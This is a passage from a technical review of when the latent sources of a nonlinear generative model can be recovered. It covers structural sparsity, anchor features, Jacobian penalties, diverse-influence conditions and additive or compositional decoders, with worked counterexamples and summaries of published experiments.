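2. If xᵢ depends on k sources, then row i of the true Jacobian, taken at k suitable settings of the sources, gives k linearly independent vectors. Also, let T(s) be the matrix of derivatives of the true sources with respect to the learned ones, so that the learned Jacobian is J·T(s). Some constant matrix T with the same support as T(s) must exist such that, at those k settings, row i of J·T is non-zero only where row i of the learned Jacobian's support has entries.
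3. The learned Jacobian's support has no more entries than the true one's.
4. For every source, there is a set of observed coordinates that all depend on it and have no other source in common. This is structural sparsity.

The learned sources then equal the true ones up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation.

In the first example above, the coordinates that depend on sources {1, 2} and {1, 3} share only source 1, and the other two pairs of coordinates share only source 2 and only source 3, respectively. In the triangular pattern, only source 3 passes the test. If we call the set of coordinates that a source affects its footprint, structural sparsity holds exactly when no source's footprint is contained in another's.

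The proof first uses assumption 2 to show that if xᵢ depends on a true source, and that source depends on a learned source, then xᵢ depends on the learned source too. Because the transition map is invertible, we can pair each true source with a different learned source on which it depends. The learned support therefore contains a copy of the true support, and by assumption 3 it contains nothing else. Now suppose that s₁ also depended on the partner of s₂. Every coordinate that depends on s₁ would then depend on that partner, and hence on s₂, so the footprint of s₁ would lie inside that of s₂, which contradicts structural sparsity.

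Part of the method comes from earlier work on sparse links between latent variables and actions or time. The proof never uses the independence of the sources.

### Cancellation

Zheng and colleagues say assumption 2 excludes ill-posed cases, and they expect it to hold almost always with enough data. That is reasonable for the first half, which mainly excludes rows that keep the same direction everywhere, as in linear mixing. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) acknowledges this exclusion for a similar assumption in a theorem that uses differences between labelled classes. The second half is much stronger than it looks.

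A linear example with Gaussian sources shows the problem. Let x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ + s₃ and x₃ = s₁ + s₃, where the sources are independent with unit variance. Each coordinate has variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1. The following decoder, with independent unit-variance Gaussian sources z, produces the same variances and covariances and therefore the same data:

x₁ = 1.41z₁

x₂ = 0.71z₁ + 1.22z₂

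x₃ = 0.71z₁ + 0.41z₂ + 1.15z₃

It has six non-zero entries, as few as the true mixing, although its sources are wrong. The true sources are

s₁ = 0.71z₁ − 0.41z₂ + 0.58z₃

s₂ = 0.71z₁ + 0.41z₂ − 0.58z₃

The contributions of z₂ and z₃ cancel in the sum x₁. This violates the rule of inheritance, because x₁ depends on s₁ and s₁ depends on z₂, but x₁ does not depend on z₂.

The difficulty remains when the mixing is nonlinear. The Darmois construction always has a triangular decoder, which for three coordinates has at most six nonzero entries. Suppose a nonlinear mixing function has the pattern {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, which also has six. The Darmois solution then reproduces the data with independent sources and satisfies assumption 3, yet it mixes the true sources. This solution is the oldest counterexample in the field, and the theorem excludes it only through the second half of assumption 2,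 not through the sparsity of the decoder. If the sources may be dependent, codes that copy the observed coordinates have an even sparser decoder, with three nonzero entries.

Cancellation is harder when there are more observed coordinates, because a combination of influences that cancels in a few of them remains visible in the rest. Zheng, Ng and Zhang account for this in a second theorem, for linear mixing of Gaussian sources. Take any group of two or more sources, and mark the entries in every row where at least two of them act. The theorem requires that, for each source in the group,

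coordinates the group affects − rank of the marked entries > coordinates that source affects

The rank limits how many coordinates a combination can cancel. If the non-zero coefficients are random and the learned matrix is the sparsest that fits, the theorem gives the mixing matrix up to order and scale, even though Gaussian sources normally leave a rotation undetermined. Our three coordinates fail this test, since 3 − 3 is less than 2. With four coordinates of each kind, twelve in all, the pattern passes, since 12 − 3 = 9 is more than the 8 coordinates each source affects. For nonlinear mixing, the corresponding theorem excludes only rotated-Gaussian maps.

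### More observations, dependent sources and partial violations

The main theorem of *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) no longer requires as many sources as observed coordinates. The mixing function only has to be injective with a Jacobian of full column rank, so a few sources can generate thousands of pixels. The other assumptions, including the one about cancellation, stay the same.

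Structural sparsity is easier to satisfy in this setting. Zheng and Zhang drew 50 random patterns for each combination of sizes, making each entry zero with probability one half, and the share that met the condition approached 100 per cent as the number of coordinates per source grew. This happens because a random coordinate depends on source j but not on source k with probability ¼, so the chance that none of m coordinates does is (¾)ᵐ. Ten sources form 90 ordered pairs, and the expected number that violate the condition is 5.1 with ten coordinates, 0.29 with twenty and 0.0009 with forty. The calculation depends on half of the entries being zero, which is a strong assumption about real data.

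Zheng and Zhang also allow some sources to violate the assumptions, but only if a label is available. In their setting, n_D of the sources may depend on one another and have dense influences, and the label changes their joint distribution. The remaining sources must be independent and structurally sparse among themselves. If the label takes at least n_D + 1 values with sufficiently different effects, the sparse sources are individually recoverable and the others are recoverable as a block. If the n_D sources are independent once the label is fixed, 2n_D + 1 values are enough to separate them too. With ten sources, three of them dense, the first result needs four label values and the second needs seven, whereas standard label-based theorems need 21.

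Both papers tested their theorems with the volume-preserving flow GIN. In the 2022 simulations, the mean correlation coefficient was highest on average when structural sparsity held, and stayed stable as the number of sources grew, while the baseline's fell. But those data also met other constraints, such as a factorised Jacobian determinant, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity. The 2023 simulations used twice as many coordinates as sources and 20 random seeds, and the models whose assumptions held again beat the baseline at every size tested.

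The two papers also report success on the triangle images of Yang and colleagues, where the learned codes appeared to control rotation, width, height and grey level. Zheng, Ng and Zhang take this as a sign that their conditions may hold in practice, though they admit that the true generating process is unknown. If these four factors are the sources, structural sparsity fails. Any pixel that changes with the triangle's width lies inside the triangle for some settings, and there it also changes with the grey level. The grey level therefore affects every pixel that width affects, and the same is true for height and rotation. In that case the theorem cannot explain the good result, and GIN had already done fairly well on such images without a sparsity penalty.

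### Anchor features

*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter pattern that comes from linear topic models. Every source must have at least two anchor features, which are observed coordinates that depend on that source only, such as a word that occurs only with one topic. Both anchors must depend on the source through the same function. Nobody has to know in advance which coordinates are the anchors, and the sources may be correlated.

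The proof has two parts. First, knowing the anchors determines the sources up to element-wise reparametrisation, because each anchor is a noisy transformation of a single source. Second, if the anchors are unknown, we can find them from the covariance matrix of the data, under further conditions on the decoder. Two anchors of the same source have the same average response to it, so they have the same covariance with any other coordinate.

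Anchors imply structural sparsity, but the reverse is false. The pattern {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} has no anchor at all.

The sparse VAE of Moran and colleagues gives each observed coordinate j its own vector wⱼ of weights, one per source zₖ, and the decoder computes that coordinate from the products wⱼₖzₖ. A spike-and-slab prior pushes most weights to nearly zero while leaving the rest free to be large. Because the decoder's input differs for each observed coordinate, it has to run once per coordinate, which makes training slower than for an ordinary VAE.

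In a small test with 1,000 samples, two sources with a correlation of 0.6 generated seven coordinates:

z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂

with added noise of variance 0.5. The sparse VAE started with five codes, switched off three of them and recovered both sources. An ordinary VAE recovered the second source fairly well but not the first. The example does not quite meet the theorem's assumption, since z₁ and 2z₁ are different functions of the source, so the method tolerates some departure from it. Moran and colleagues also report better predictions than competing models on held-out text and film ratings.

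They restrict the method to data in which each coordinate has a fixed meaning, such as the activity of a particular gene. They consider it unsuitable for images, because a given pixel may show an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next. If an object can appear anywhere in the image, each of its properties affects every pixel for some setting of the latent factors, so the support of the Jacobian has no zeros.

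### Penalising the size of the entries

The size of a support changes only in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization* (Rhodes and Lee, 2021) adds an L1 penalty on the decoder's Jacobian to the objective of a β-VAE.

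They aim to resolve the ambiguity that remains in a VAE when orthogonal influences have equal length, as with the positions of two identical dots that move about an image. When the dots are apart, their positions influence different pixels. Rotating the two sources by 45 degrees then leaves the sum of the influences' squared entries unchanged but multiplies their L1 norm by 1.41.

Rhodes and Lee tested the penalty on images of three such dots, on images that each combine four photographs of a robot arm, and on 16 × 16 patches of natural photographs. With ten codes, training on the first two data sets took about 2.5 hours per model, against 45 minutes for a β-VAE, because estimating the Jacobian requires an extra run of the decoder for each code. On the natural patches, individual codes had more localised effects than in the β-VAE. On the data with known factors, the penalty brought the codes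 closer to individual factors within small regions of source space. Rhodes and Lee do not expect it to improve scores over the whole data set, because the pairing between codes and factors may change between regions.

Minimising the L1 norm and minimising the number of nonzero entries can lead to different decoders. The table compares three decoders that produce the same Gaussian data in the linear example above.

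| Decoder | Rows of the matrix | Non-zero entries | L1 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True mixing | (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) | 6 | 6.00 |
| Triangular | (1.41, 0, 0), (0.71, 1.22, 0), (0.71, 0.41, 1.15) | 6 | 5.62 |
| Symmetric | (1.33, 0.33, 0.33), (0.33, 1.33, 0.33), (0.33, 0.33, 1.33) | 9 | 6.00 |

The L1 norm is lower for the triangular decoder than for the true one, and it does not distinguish the true decoder from one with no zeros. It also depends on the scale of the codes, since doubling a code's range halves its influence, so another part of the model must fix that scale. The L1 penalty averages over the data, whereas the support indicates whether a coordinate ever depends on a source. The penalty can therefore favor a decoder in which each code changes a few pixels at a time, even if those pixels differ from image to image. This makes it better suited to moving objects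 than a penalty on the support, but the structural sparsity theorem does not cover it.

In their experiments, Zheng, Ng and Zhang penalised the L1 norm of the unmixing function's Jacobian, although their theorem concerns the mixing function. A sparse matrix often has a dense inverse. In the table, for example, the inverse of the true mixing matrix has nine non-zero entries, and the inverse of the triangular one has six. For the experiments with labels, Zheng and Zhang instead penalised the mixing Jacobian with the minimax concave penalty, which behaves like the L1 norm for small entries but stops growing for large ones, so it is closer to a count of non-zero entries.

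### Diverse influences without zeros

If every speaker reaches every microphone, the Jacobian has no zero entries. Instead of sparsity, *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) requires the observed coordinates to respond to the sources in sufficiently different proportions. The sources can be dependent, and every coordinate can depend on every source.

With two sources, we can plot each observed coordinate as a point whose position is its pair of derivatives, (∂xᵢ/∂s₁, ∂xᵢ/∂s₂). Draw a diamond around the points, centred at the origin with its corners on the axes, and draw the largest ellipse that fits inside the diamond. Nguyen and Fu's condition is that the convex hull of the points (the shape that a rubber band stretched around them would take) contains the ellipse and touches it only where the diamond does. With n sources, the diamond becomes the set of vectors y with

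|y₁|/w₁ + … + |yₙ|/wₙ ≤ 1

where the widths wₖ may vary with the source setting.

Let both widths be 1, so that the ellipse is a circle of radius 0.71. Eight coordinates with derivatives (±0.8, ±0.2) and (±0.2, ±0.8) meet the condition. Their hull is an octagon with four sides that lie along the diamond's sides, 0.71 from the centre, and four that are 0.8 from the centre. If we change the values to 0.6 and 0.4, the second four are only 0.6 from the centre and cut through the circle, so the condition fails. Each source must therefore dominate some coordinates, raising at least one and lowering at least one, though other sources can affect them too. With the smallest possible number of coordinates, 2n, each point is at a corner of the diamond and each coordinate depends on a single source, much like an anchor feature.

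Training maximizes the average of log det(JᵀJ) over autoencoders that reconstruct the data exactly, with the absolute values in each row of J summing to at most a constant C. Replacing the true decoder with another multiplies its Jacobian by a matrix T. Once the sources are rescaled so that the true diamond matches the limit C, T must keep the hull within the diamond, and therefore also the ellipsoid inside the hull. No ellipsoid in the diamond has a larger volume, so T cannot increase the volume, and a volume-preserving T must be a rotation or reflection. The condition on where the hull touches the ellipsoid then restricts T to permutations and sign changes.

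This argument applies at each point separately, and continuity ensures that the permutation is the same everywhere. But Nguyen and Fu allow the widths to vary freely, while the limit C is fixed. Rescaling each source separately can make the widths match C at every point only if wₖ depends on sₖ alone. Otherwise no decoder reaches the maximum volume everywhere, and the argument fails. Another of their theorems requires the condition only at a finite, sufficiently dense set of N points and bounds the average error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√N under further regularity conditions.

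They tested the method with five sources and 60 coordinates on linear mixtures (A), mildly distorted linear mixtures (B) and random neural networks in which half of the coordinates each depend mainly on one source (C). The scores are the average R², which measures how well each learned source predicts the true source it is matched with.

| Method | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
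| Diverse influence | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| L1 penalty on the Jacobian | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| IMA contrast | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The researchers designed these mixtures to meet the diversity condition, at least approximately. They chose the penalty weights of all methods on separate data with known sources, which a real application would not have. The advantage also depends on having many coordinates. With three sources of type C and 40 coordinates, the method scored 0.90 and the L1 penalty scored 0.80. With ten coordinates, the scores were 0.71 and 0.75, and with five, fewer than the necessary six, they were 0.64 and 0.78.

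A more realistic test used a simulator of gene regulation, where five regulating proteins controlled 178 genes according to a network from published experiments. The researchers could not enforce the diversity condition, but it is plausible because regulators activate some genes and repress others. The method's mean correlation coefficient was close to 1, compared with 0.66 for the L1 penalty and 0.57 for a plain autoencoder.

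### Partial recovery from overlaps

When full recovery is impossible, the pattern of dependence may still separate some sources from others. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of observed coordinates, such as the pixels of two objects. Some sources affect both sets, some affect only the first, and some affect only the second. The paper proves that the learned versions of these three groups do not mix with one another. Repeating the comparison for other sets would separate every region of a Venn diagram of the sources. The paper also proves that the support of the Jacobian can be recovered, up to the order of the sources.

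The assumptions are a density that is positive everywhere, a learned support no larger than the true one, and a version of assumption 2 that again rules out cancellation. The paper does not require independent sources, but its proof uses independence at one step, and the theorem is false without it. The triangular pattern gives a counterexample. Its second and third coordinates both depend on s₃, and only the second depends on s₂. Replacing s₂ with s₂ + s₃ meets every assumption but mixes an unshared source with a shared one.

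Assuming independent sources is not enough to make the theorem hold either. Suppose that one set of coordinates depends on sources 1, 2 and 3, and the other on 3 and 4, with all four sources independent and Gaussian. If we rotate the pair (s₁, s₂) by an angle equal to s₃, the new pair is still Gaussian and statistically independent of s₃, and the support is unchanged, but the new sources are functions of s₃ as well as of s₁ and s₂.

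The rule of inheritance still gives a weaker, one-way guarantee. A true source can depend only on its own partner and on the partners of sources whose footprints contain its own. In this example, s₃ can be recovered by itself, but the learned versions of s₁ and s₂ may contain information about s₃.

Zheng, Li and colleagues also propose a weaker condition for full recovery, called sufficient diversity. It adds to structural sparsity two more ways to single out a source within a set of coordinates that together depend on all the sources. The source may be the only one that affects one coordinate and none of the others, or the only one that affects all the coordinates except one. The triangular pattern meets this condition, so the theorem again needs independent sources. When the sources are independent, it is enough that no two footprints are identical. By the rule of inheritance, a source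 with a footprint that no other contains depends only on its partner. Any other source could also depend on partners with larger footprints, but it must be independent of the sources they represent. At most one increasing and one decreasing smooth, invertible function can turn one fixed distribution on a line into another, so this extra dependence disappears.

In simulations with 10,000 samples and three to five dimensions, the mean correlation coefficient was high only for patterns that met the condition, not for fully dense ones. The researchers then added an L1 penalty on the Jacobian to three existing methods and measured the disentanglement part of DCI over three seeds. For FactorVAE, it rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on 3DShapes and from 0.35 to 0.38 on MPI3D, the robot-arm photographs that Rhodes and Lee also used. For a diffusion model, it rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on 3DShapes but fell from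 0.68 to 0.67 on MPI3D. For a generative adversarial network, no change exceeded 0.02. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. The Jacobian penalty did better in eight of nine comparisons with an L1 penalty on the codes themselves, as sparse autoencoders use.

### Dependence on the observed coordinates

All these conditions depend on which quantities we choose as the observed coordinates. If we rotate the observations with an orthogonal matrix Q, the Jacobian becomes QJ, and

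(QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀQᵀQJ = JᵀJ

Rotating the influences preserves their lengths, the angles between them and the IMA contrast, but usually changes their support completely. For example, two sources with influences (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have their own anchor feature. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the influences are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are still orthogonal, but both coordinates now depend on both sources. Structural sparsity no longer holds, and the L1 norm has risen from 2 to 2.83.

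The same thing happens when we replace a photograph's pixels with the strengths of its spatial frequencies, as image compression does. This change can be an exact rotation, which loses no information, but a source that altered a few neighbouring pixels now alters nearly every coordinate.

Nguyen and Fu's condition is just as sensitive, because it concerns the rows of the Jacobian. For example, four observed coordinates with derivatives (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) meet the condition, but a suitable rotation of the observations turns these rows into (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The convex hull of the new rows is a triangle with a corner at the origin, so it cannot contain an ellipse centred there.

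Rescaling each observed coordinate separately, for instance by measuring one gene's activity in different units or on a logarithmic scale, preserves sparsity but generally not orthogonality. The rescaling multiplies each row of the Jacobian by a non-zero factor, so the support stays the same. A sparsity condition therefore suits data whose individual coordinates are meaningful, such as genes or words, while orthogonality needs a meaningful way to measure distances and angles between whole observations.

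## Limits on how groups of factors interact in the decoder

Most of the theorems so far are about separating every source from every other, which can be the wrong goal for a scene with several objects. In a picture of two balls, for example, each ball has a horizontal and a vertical position. We want one part of the representation to describe the first ball and another part to describe the second. It matters less whether a part uses horizontal and vertical coordinates, diagonal ones, or an angle and a distance, because all of these describe the same ball.

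Block identifiability is the precise form of this goal. The sources form blocks, one per object, and any two models that fit the data must agree up to the order of the blocks and an invertible transformation inside each block. The transition map can therefore mix a ball's coordinates with each other but not with the other ball's. If every block contains a single source, this is the usual recovery up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation.

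The theorems below reach this goal by assuming limits on how blocks interact in the mixing function. They do not assume independent sources, so they suit scenes, where the presence of separate objects can be correlated. For example, a scene with a coffee cup is more likely to contain a table.

### One object per pixel

The strictest limit comes from Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. At each setting of the sources, every pixel may respond to at most one block. They call such a function compositional. To measure departures from this condition, let gᵢₖ be the length of the vector of derivatives of pixel i with respect to the sources in block k. The compositional contrast is

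C = Σᵢ Σⱼ﹤ₖ gᵢⱼ gᵢₖ

It multiplies each pixel's responses to two blocks and sums these products over all pixels and all pairs of blocks, so it is zero exactly when no pixel responds to more than one block.

Compositionality alone does not determine what counts as one object. Suppose there are four balls and the true blocks are {A, B} and {C, D}. A decoder with the blocks {A, C} and {B, D} is just as compositional. Brady and colleagues therefore also require each block to be irreducible. Divide the pixels that respond to a block into any two non-empty sets, and let J₁ and J₂ be the corresponding rows of the Jacobian. Irreducibility means that

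rank(J₁ and J₂ together) < rank(J₁) + rank(J₂)

The rank is the number of independent directions of change that can be detected in a set of pixels. Both directions of a single ball's movement can be detected in either the left or the right half of its outline, so each half has rank 2, but the two halves together still have rank 2. If a block contains two balls, each ball's pixels have rank 2 and the pixels of both balls together have rank 4, so the block is reducible.

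By the theorem, a smooth, invertible, compositional decoder recovers the blocks if the true mixing function has the same properties and is also irreducible. The Jacobians of the two functions differ only by an invertible matrix, so the rows for any set of pixels have the same rank in both. If the decoder divided one object's pixels between two learned blocks, the rows for the two sets would have their non-zero entries in different columns. The rank of all the rows together would then be the sum of the two sets' ranks, which irreducibility forbids. Each object therefore belongs to one learned block. Every learned block must also have an object, because otherwise its codes would affect no pixel and the decoder would not be invertible. With as many blocks as objects, each block gets exactly one object.

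The theorem also assumes that every combination of source values can occur. Together with compositionality, this means that each pixel can only ever respond to one object. Suppose a pixel responds to ball A in one scene and to ball B in another. If we move B in the first scene to its position in the second, B cannot affect the pixel while the pixel responds to A, so the response to A stays the same throughout. If we instead move A in the second scene to its position in the first, we reach the same combined scene, and by the same argument the pixel must also respond to B there, which contradicts compositionality. Two objects can therefore never appear in the same part of the image, even at different times. Some of the later theorems avoid this restriction by allowing scenes with overlapping objects to be excluded.

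Brady and colleagues trained 180 autoencoders on artificial data with two, three or five blocks. A neural network mapped each block of three sources to its own 20 observed coordinates. The score was the R² with which a learned block predicts its matching true block, minus the highest R² with which it predicts any other true block. Models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast scored well, whether the sources were independent or dependent, and models with high contrast scored worse.

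They then examined three existing types of model on images of two to four simple shapes: MONet and Slot Attention, which are designed to separate objects, and an autoencoder that decodes each block into an image and sums the images. None of them explicitly minimises the contrast, yet the score again tended to rise as the contrast and the reconstruction error fell. These models had more codes than true sources, which the theorem does not cover, and their blocks contained some information about other objects.

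### Images that are sums of objects

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, let several objects affect the same pixel as long as their contributions add up:

f(s) = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + …

Here s₁ stands for all the sources in the first block, and f₁ draws the first object. For twice continuously differentiable functions of unrestricted sources, this is equivalent to requiring

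∂²f/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ = 0

whenever sᵢ and sⱼ belong to different blocks. The effect of moving one ball then does not depend on where the other one is. Every compositional function of this kind is additive, but not the reverse. The theory also covers contributions that multiply, because taking the logarithm of the pixel values turns products into sums.

Additivity is useless if f is linear. A linear function is a sum over blocks however we choose the blocks, so any invertible mixing of the sources gives another additive decoder. Nonlinearity alone is not enough either. Consider the bowl-shaped surface

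x = (s₁, s₂, s₁² + s₂²)

If we rotate the two sources, the third coordinate keeps its form and the first two remain linear, so the rotated model is also additive.

Lachapelle and colleagues exclude both cases with a condition they call sufficient nonlinearity. At every point, the first derivatives of f with respect to each source and the second derivatives with respect to each pair of sources within a block must together be linearly independent. The pairs include each source paired with itself. Two balls with two coordinates each give 4 first derivatives and 6 second derivatives. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 coordinates, more than enough for ten independent vectors. The bowl violates the condition because its two second derivatives are both (0, 0, 2).

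The proof is short when each block has one source. Write the true sources s₁ and s₂ as functions of the learned codes z₁ and z₂, and differentiate the learned decoder with respect to both codes. The result is zero because the decoder is additive, so the chain rule gives

0 = f₁′ ∂₁∂₂s₁ + f₁″ ∂₁s₁ ∂₂s₁ + f₂′ ∂₁∂₂s₂ + f₂″ ∂₁s₂ ∂₂s₂

Because the four vectors f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ are linearly independent, each coefficient must be zero. In particular, ∂₁s₁ ∂₂s₁ = 0, so at every point s₁ depends on only one of the codes. The same holds for s₂.

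This result is local. If the range of the sources consists of separate pieces, the pairing of sources with codes could differ between pieces. Even in a connected range, the scale of a code could vary if the range is U-shaped. The same height of the first ball then occurs with the second ball low and with the second ball high, but not in between, so the first ball's code could use a different scale in each arm of the U. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore also assume that the range is connected and that each object's image determines its sources. Along a connected range, each learned object image can differ from the true one only by a fixed image, so one learned block determines the true object image, and therefore the object's sources, everywhere in the range.

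The experiments on additivity used images of two balls and compared an additive decoder with an ordinary one over ten runs each. The first row of the table gives rank correlations, and the other two rows give the R² of a regression tree.

| What varies | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heights only, never both in the upper half | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Both coordinates of each ball, sampled independently | 0.54 | 0.92 |
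| Both coordinates of each ball, sampled with dependence | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Both decoders reconstructed the images accurately, so the differences come from how they represented the balls. The 0.71 in the first row is close to the 0.70 that the sum of two independent uniform sources would score against either source. In the other two data sets, the researchers removed every image in which one ball hid part of the other.

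### More complex interactions within objects than between them

The brightness of a patch is roughly the strength of the lamp multiplied by the reflectance of the surface. An additive decoder cannot represent this product unless we can transform the pixel values first. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) allows interactions between blocks of factors, provided that interactions within a block are more complex, as measured by the order of the decoder's derivatives.

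| Order n | Condition on sources sᵢ and sⱼ in different blocks | A pixel that satisfies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | They never affect the same pixel at the same setting | g(s₁) |
| 1 | All second derivatives with respect to sᵢ and sⱼ are zero | g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) |
| 2 | All third derivatives that involve both sᵢ and sⱼ are zero | g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + c·s₁s₂ |

Compositional functions are the case n = 0, and additive functions are the case n = 1. For larger n, blocks may interact through polynomials of degree at most n, while the image of each object can be arbitrarily complicated.

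The asymmetry lies in the second half of the assumption, which requires that, at every setting of the sources, no block can be split into two parts whose interaction has order n or less. For a block with one source and n = 1, this means that the second derivative with respect to that source is never zero, which excludes linear functions. But the bowl meets this requirement and is still not identifiable, so the theorem needs a further condition on the independence of the derivatives, similar to sufficient nonlinearity.

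Moving from n = 1 to n = 2 makes the condition depend on how we measure each object's properties. Compositionality and additivity do not depend on this, since a function of s₁ plus a function of s₂ keeps that form when we change either scale. But if we measure both sources on a logarithmic scale, so that s₁ = exp(u₁) and s₂ = exp(u₂), the product s₁s₂ becomes exp(u₁ + u₂), whose mixed derivatives of every order are non-zero. The condition for n = 2 therefore assumes that suitable scales exist.

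Brady and colleagues prove that the blocks can be recovered for n = 0, 1 and 2. In all three cases, they differentiate f′ = f ∘ h until the terms between blocks disappear, then use independence to separate the remaining terms. They conjecture that this strategy works for every n.

Penalising third derivatives would take a lot of computation, so the experiments use a substitute. The decoder is a Transformer in which each pixel has an attention weight for every block, which controls how much the pixel depends on that block. The penalty multiplies the weights for every pair of blocks at each pixel and adds up the products. It has the same form as the compositional contrast but needs no derivatives. On images of simple shapes and on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six objects, this decoder separated objects more reliably than an unpenalised Transformer, and about as well as models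 with more built-in assumptions about objects. However, the penalty is zero only if each pixel attends to at most one block. It therefore pushes the decoder towards the strictest condition, n = 0, and the results do not directly test the theorem for n = 2.

### Ordering the conditions

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) places these conditions in one framework. It defines independence between blocks by how they act on the observation, regardless of the distribution of the sources. The table lists the paper's four types of independence and adds orthogonality for comparison.

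| Type | Condition on different blocks | What the theorem needs besides irreducible blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D (disjoint) | They affect no pixel in common | Nothing more |
| S (sparsity gap) | Any mixing of blocks increases the smallest possible number of non-zero entries in the Jacobian | Nothing more |
| M (mutual non-inclusion) | No source's set of pixels contains that of a source in another block | A learned Jacobian no denser than the true one, and no cancellation |
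| Hₙ (higher order) | All nth derivatives that involve both blocks are zero | Separability, a condition on the independence of derivatives |
| O (orthogonal) | Their influences are orthogonal | Assumptions about the distribution of the sources |

Type D implies all the others. Types H₂ and H₃ correspond to n = 1 and n = 2 in the previous table, and Hₙ implies Hₙ₊₁. Type S implies type M if each block is described in the coordinates that make the Jacobian sparsest. A looser condition between blocks does not always give a more general theorem, because each type defines irreducibility differently. A block may be irreducible under type D but not under type S, so the type S theorem allows more overlap between objects but requires more cohesion within each.

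The theorems for types D, M, S and Hₙ do not require the sources to be statistically independent, only that their density be positive on an open set. This condition is not enough for orthogonality, because even a local isometry leaves a rotation undetermined.

The theorem for type M extends structural sparsity from single sources to blocks and needs the same strong assumption about cancellation. The theorem for type Hₙ covers every order, including those for which Brady and colleagues had only a conjecture. Its definition of separability refers to a single setting of the sources, but the proof uses the condition at every setting, so we should read the theorem as requiring that.

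Matthes and colleagues also cover decoders that are not fully invertible. If two balls look identical, swapping them leaves the image unchanged, so any encoder must switch the two labels abruptly somewhere, whereas a decoder need not. They trained an additive decoder on images of two balls with colours between green and red, and the blocks matched the true balls with a score of 99.6 out of 100 over five runs.

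Their theorem for extending local recovery to the whole range requires that every loop in source space can shrink to a point. They apply it to two balls that never overlap, but this case fails the requirement because one ball can circle the other, and that loop cannot shrink without a collision. They give a weaker condition on loops that could replace this one, but do not check it for the two balls.

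### How much overlap the contrast tolerates

Matthes and colleagues asked whether the compositional contrast could work as a surrogate loss for type S, in place of the number of non-zero entries. The contrast cannot reach zero if objects share pixels, but its minimum might still be at the right solution.

They prove this for a small linear example. Two sources affect five coordinates, with the Jacobian rows

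(1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1)

The matrix has six non-zero entries. Subtracting one column from the other cancels the shared entry but adds two new ones, raising the total to seven. The true sources have a contrast of 1, and rotating them by 45 degrees raises it to 2. If the scale of the codes is limited, as the L1 norm also requires, only the true sources, up to order and scale, minimise the contrast.

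The result depends on how much the sources overlap. If the two sources share three coordinates instead of one, so that each shares three of its five, the contrast of the true sources is 3. Replacing s₂ with s₁ + s₂, and keeping s₁, cancels all the shared entries in the first column and lowers the contrast to 2, so minimising the contrast would select the wrong sources.

Matthes and colleagues trained 120 autoencoders on data generated by neural networks, with two, three or five blocks of three sources each. Neighbouring blocks shared 0, 5, 20 or 50 per cent of their coordinates. When the overlap was small, models with low contrast and low reconstruction error reliably recovered the blocks. As the overlap grew, training more often ended in a poor solution, which they attribute to local minima. Another possible cause, based on the linear example, is that a wrong solution may have the lowest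 contrast when the overlap is large enough.

### Correct images of unseen combinations

Limiting the interactions between objects offers something that recovery of the sources does not. In the first ball experiment of Lachapelle and colleagues, the training images never showed both balls in the upper half. An additive function nevertheless determines what such an image must look like:

f(high, high) = f(high, low) + f(low, high) − f(low, low)

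All three images on the right are in the training range. Adding the first two gives a picture with both balls high and both balls low, and subtracting the third removes the low ones. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their recovery theorem, the learned decoder agrees with the true mixing function on every combination of block values, provided each value occurs somewhere in training. They call this Cartesian-product extrapolation.

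Recovering the sources on the training images would not be enough for this, because an unrestricted decoder could represent both heights perfectly in every training scene and still produce an arbitrary image when both balls are high. In the experiment, only the additive decoder generated the missing images. On images from the unseen region, the rank correlation between the recovered and true heights was 0.90 for the additive model and 0.74 for the ordinary one.

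The argument also works for the interactions that Brady and colleagues allow. If a pixel contains the term c·s₁s₂, take four scenes at the corners of a small rectangle with sides a and b in the space of the two sources. The combination

f(s₁ + a, s₂ + b) − f(s₁ + a, s₂) − f(s₁, s₂ + b) + f(s₁, s₂)

equals abc, since everything else cancels. A small region of the training data therefore fixes c, and the same c applies everywhere. An arbitrary interaction would have no such constant to carry over.

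The guarantee covers only new combinations of familiar values, so it does not apply to a ball higher than any in training. The training data must also vary enough. If both balls were always at the same height as each other, the scenes would form a line in source space, and we could not work out which ball contributed what. A new combination may also be impossible in the real world. If both balls are at the same spot, the formula adds their brightness where one ball should hide the other.

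### Structured and unstructured decoders compared

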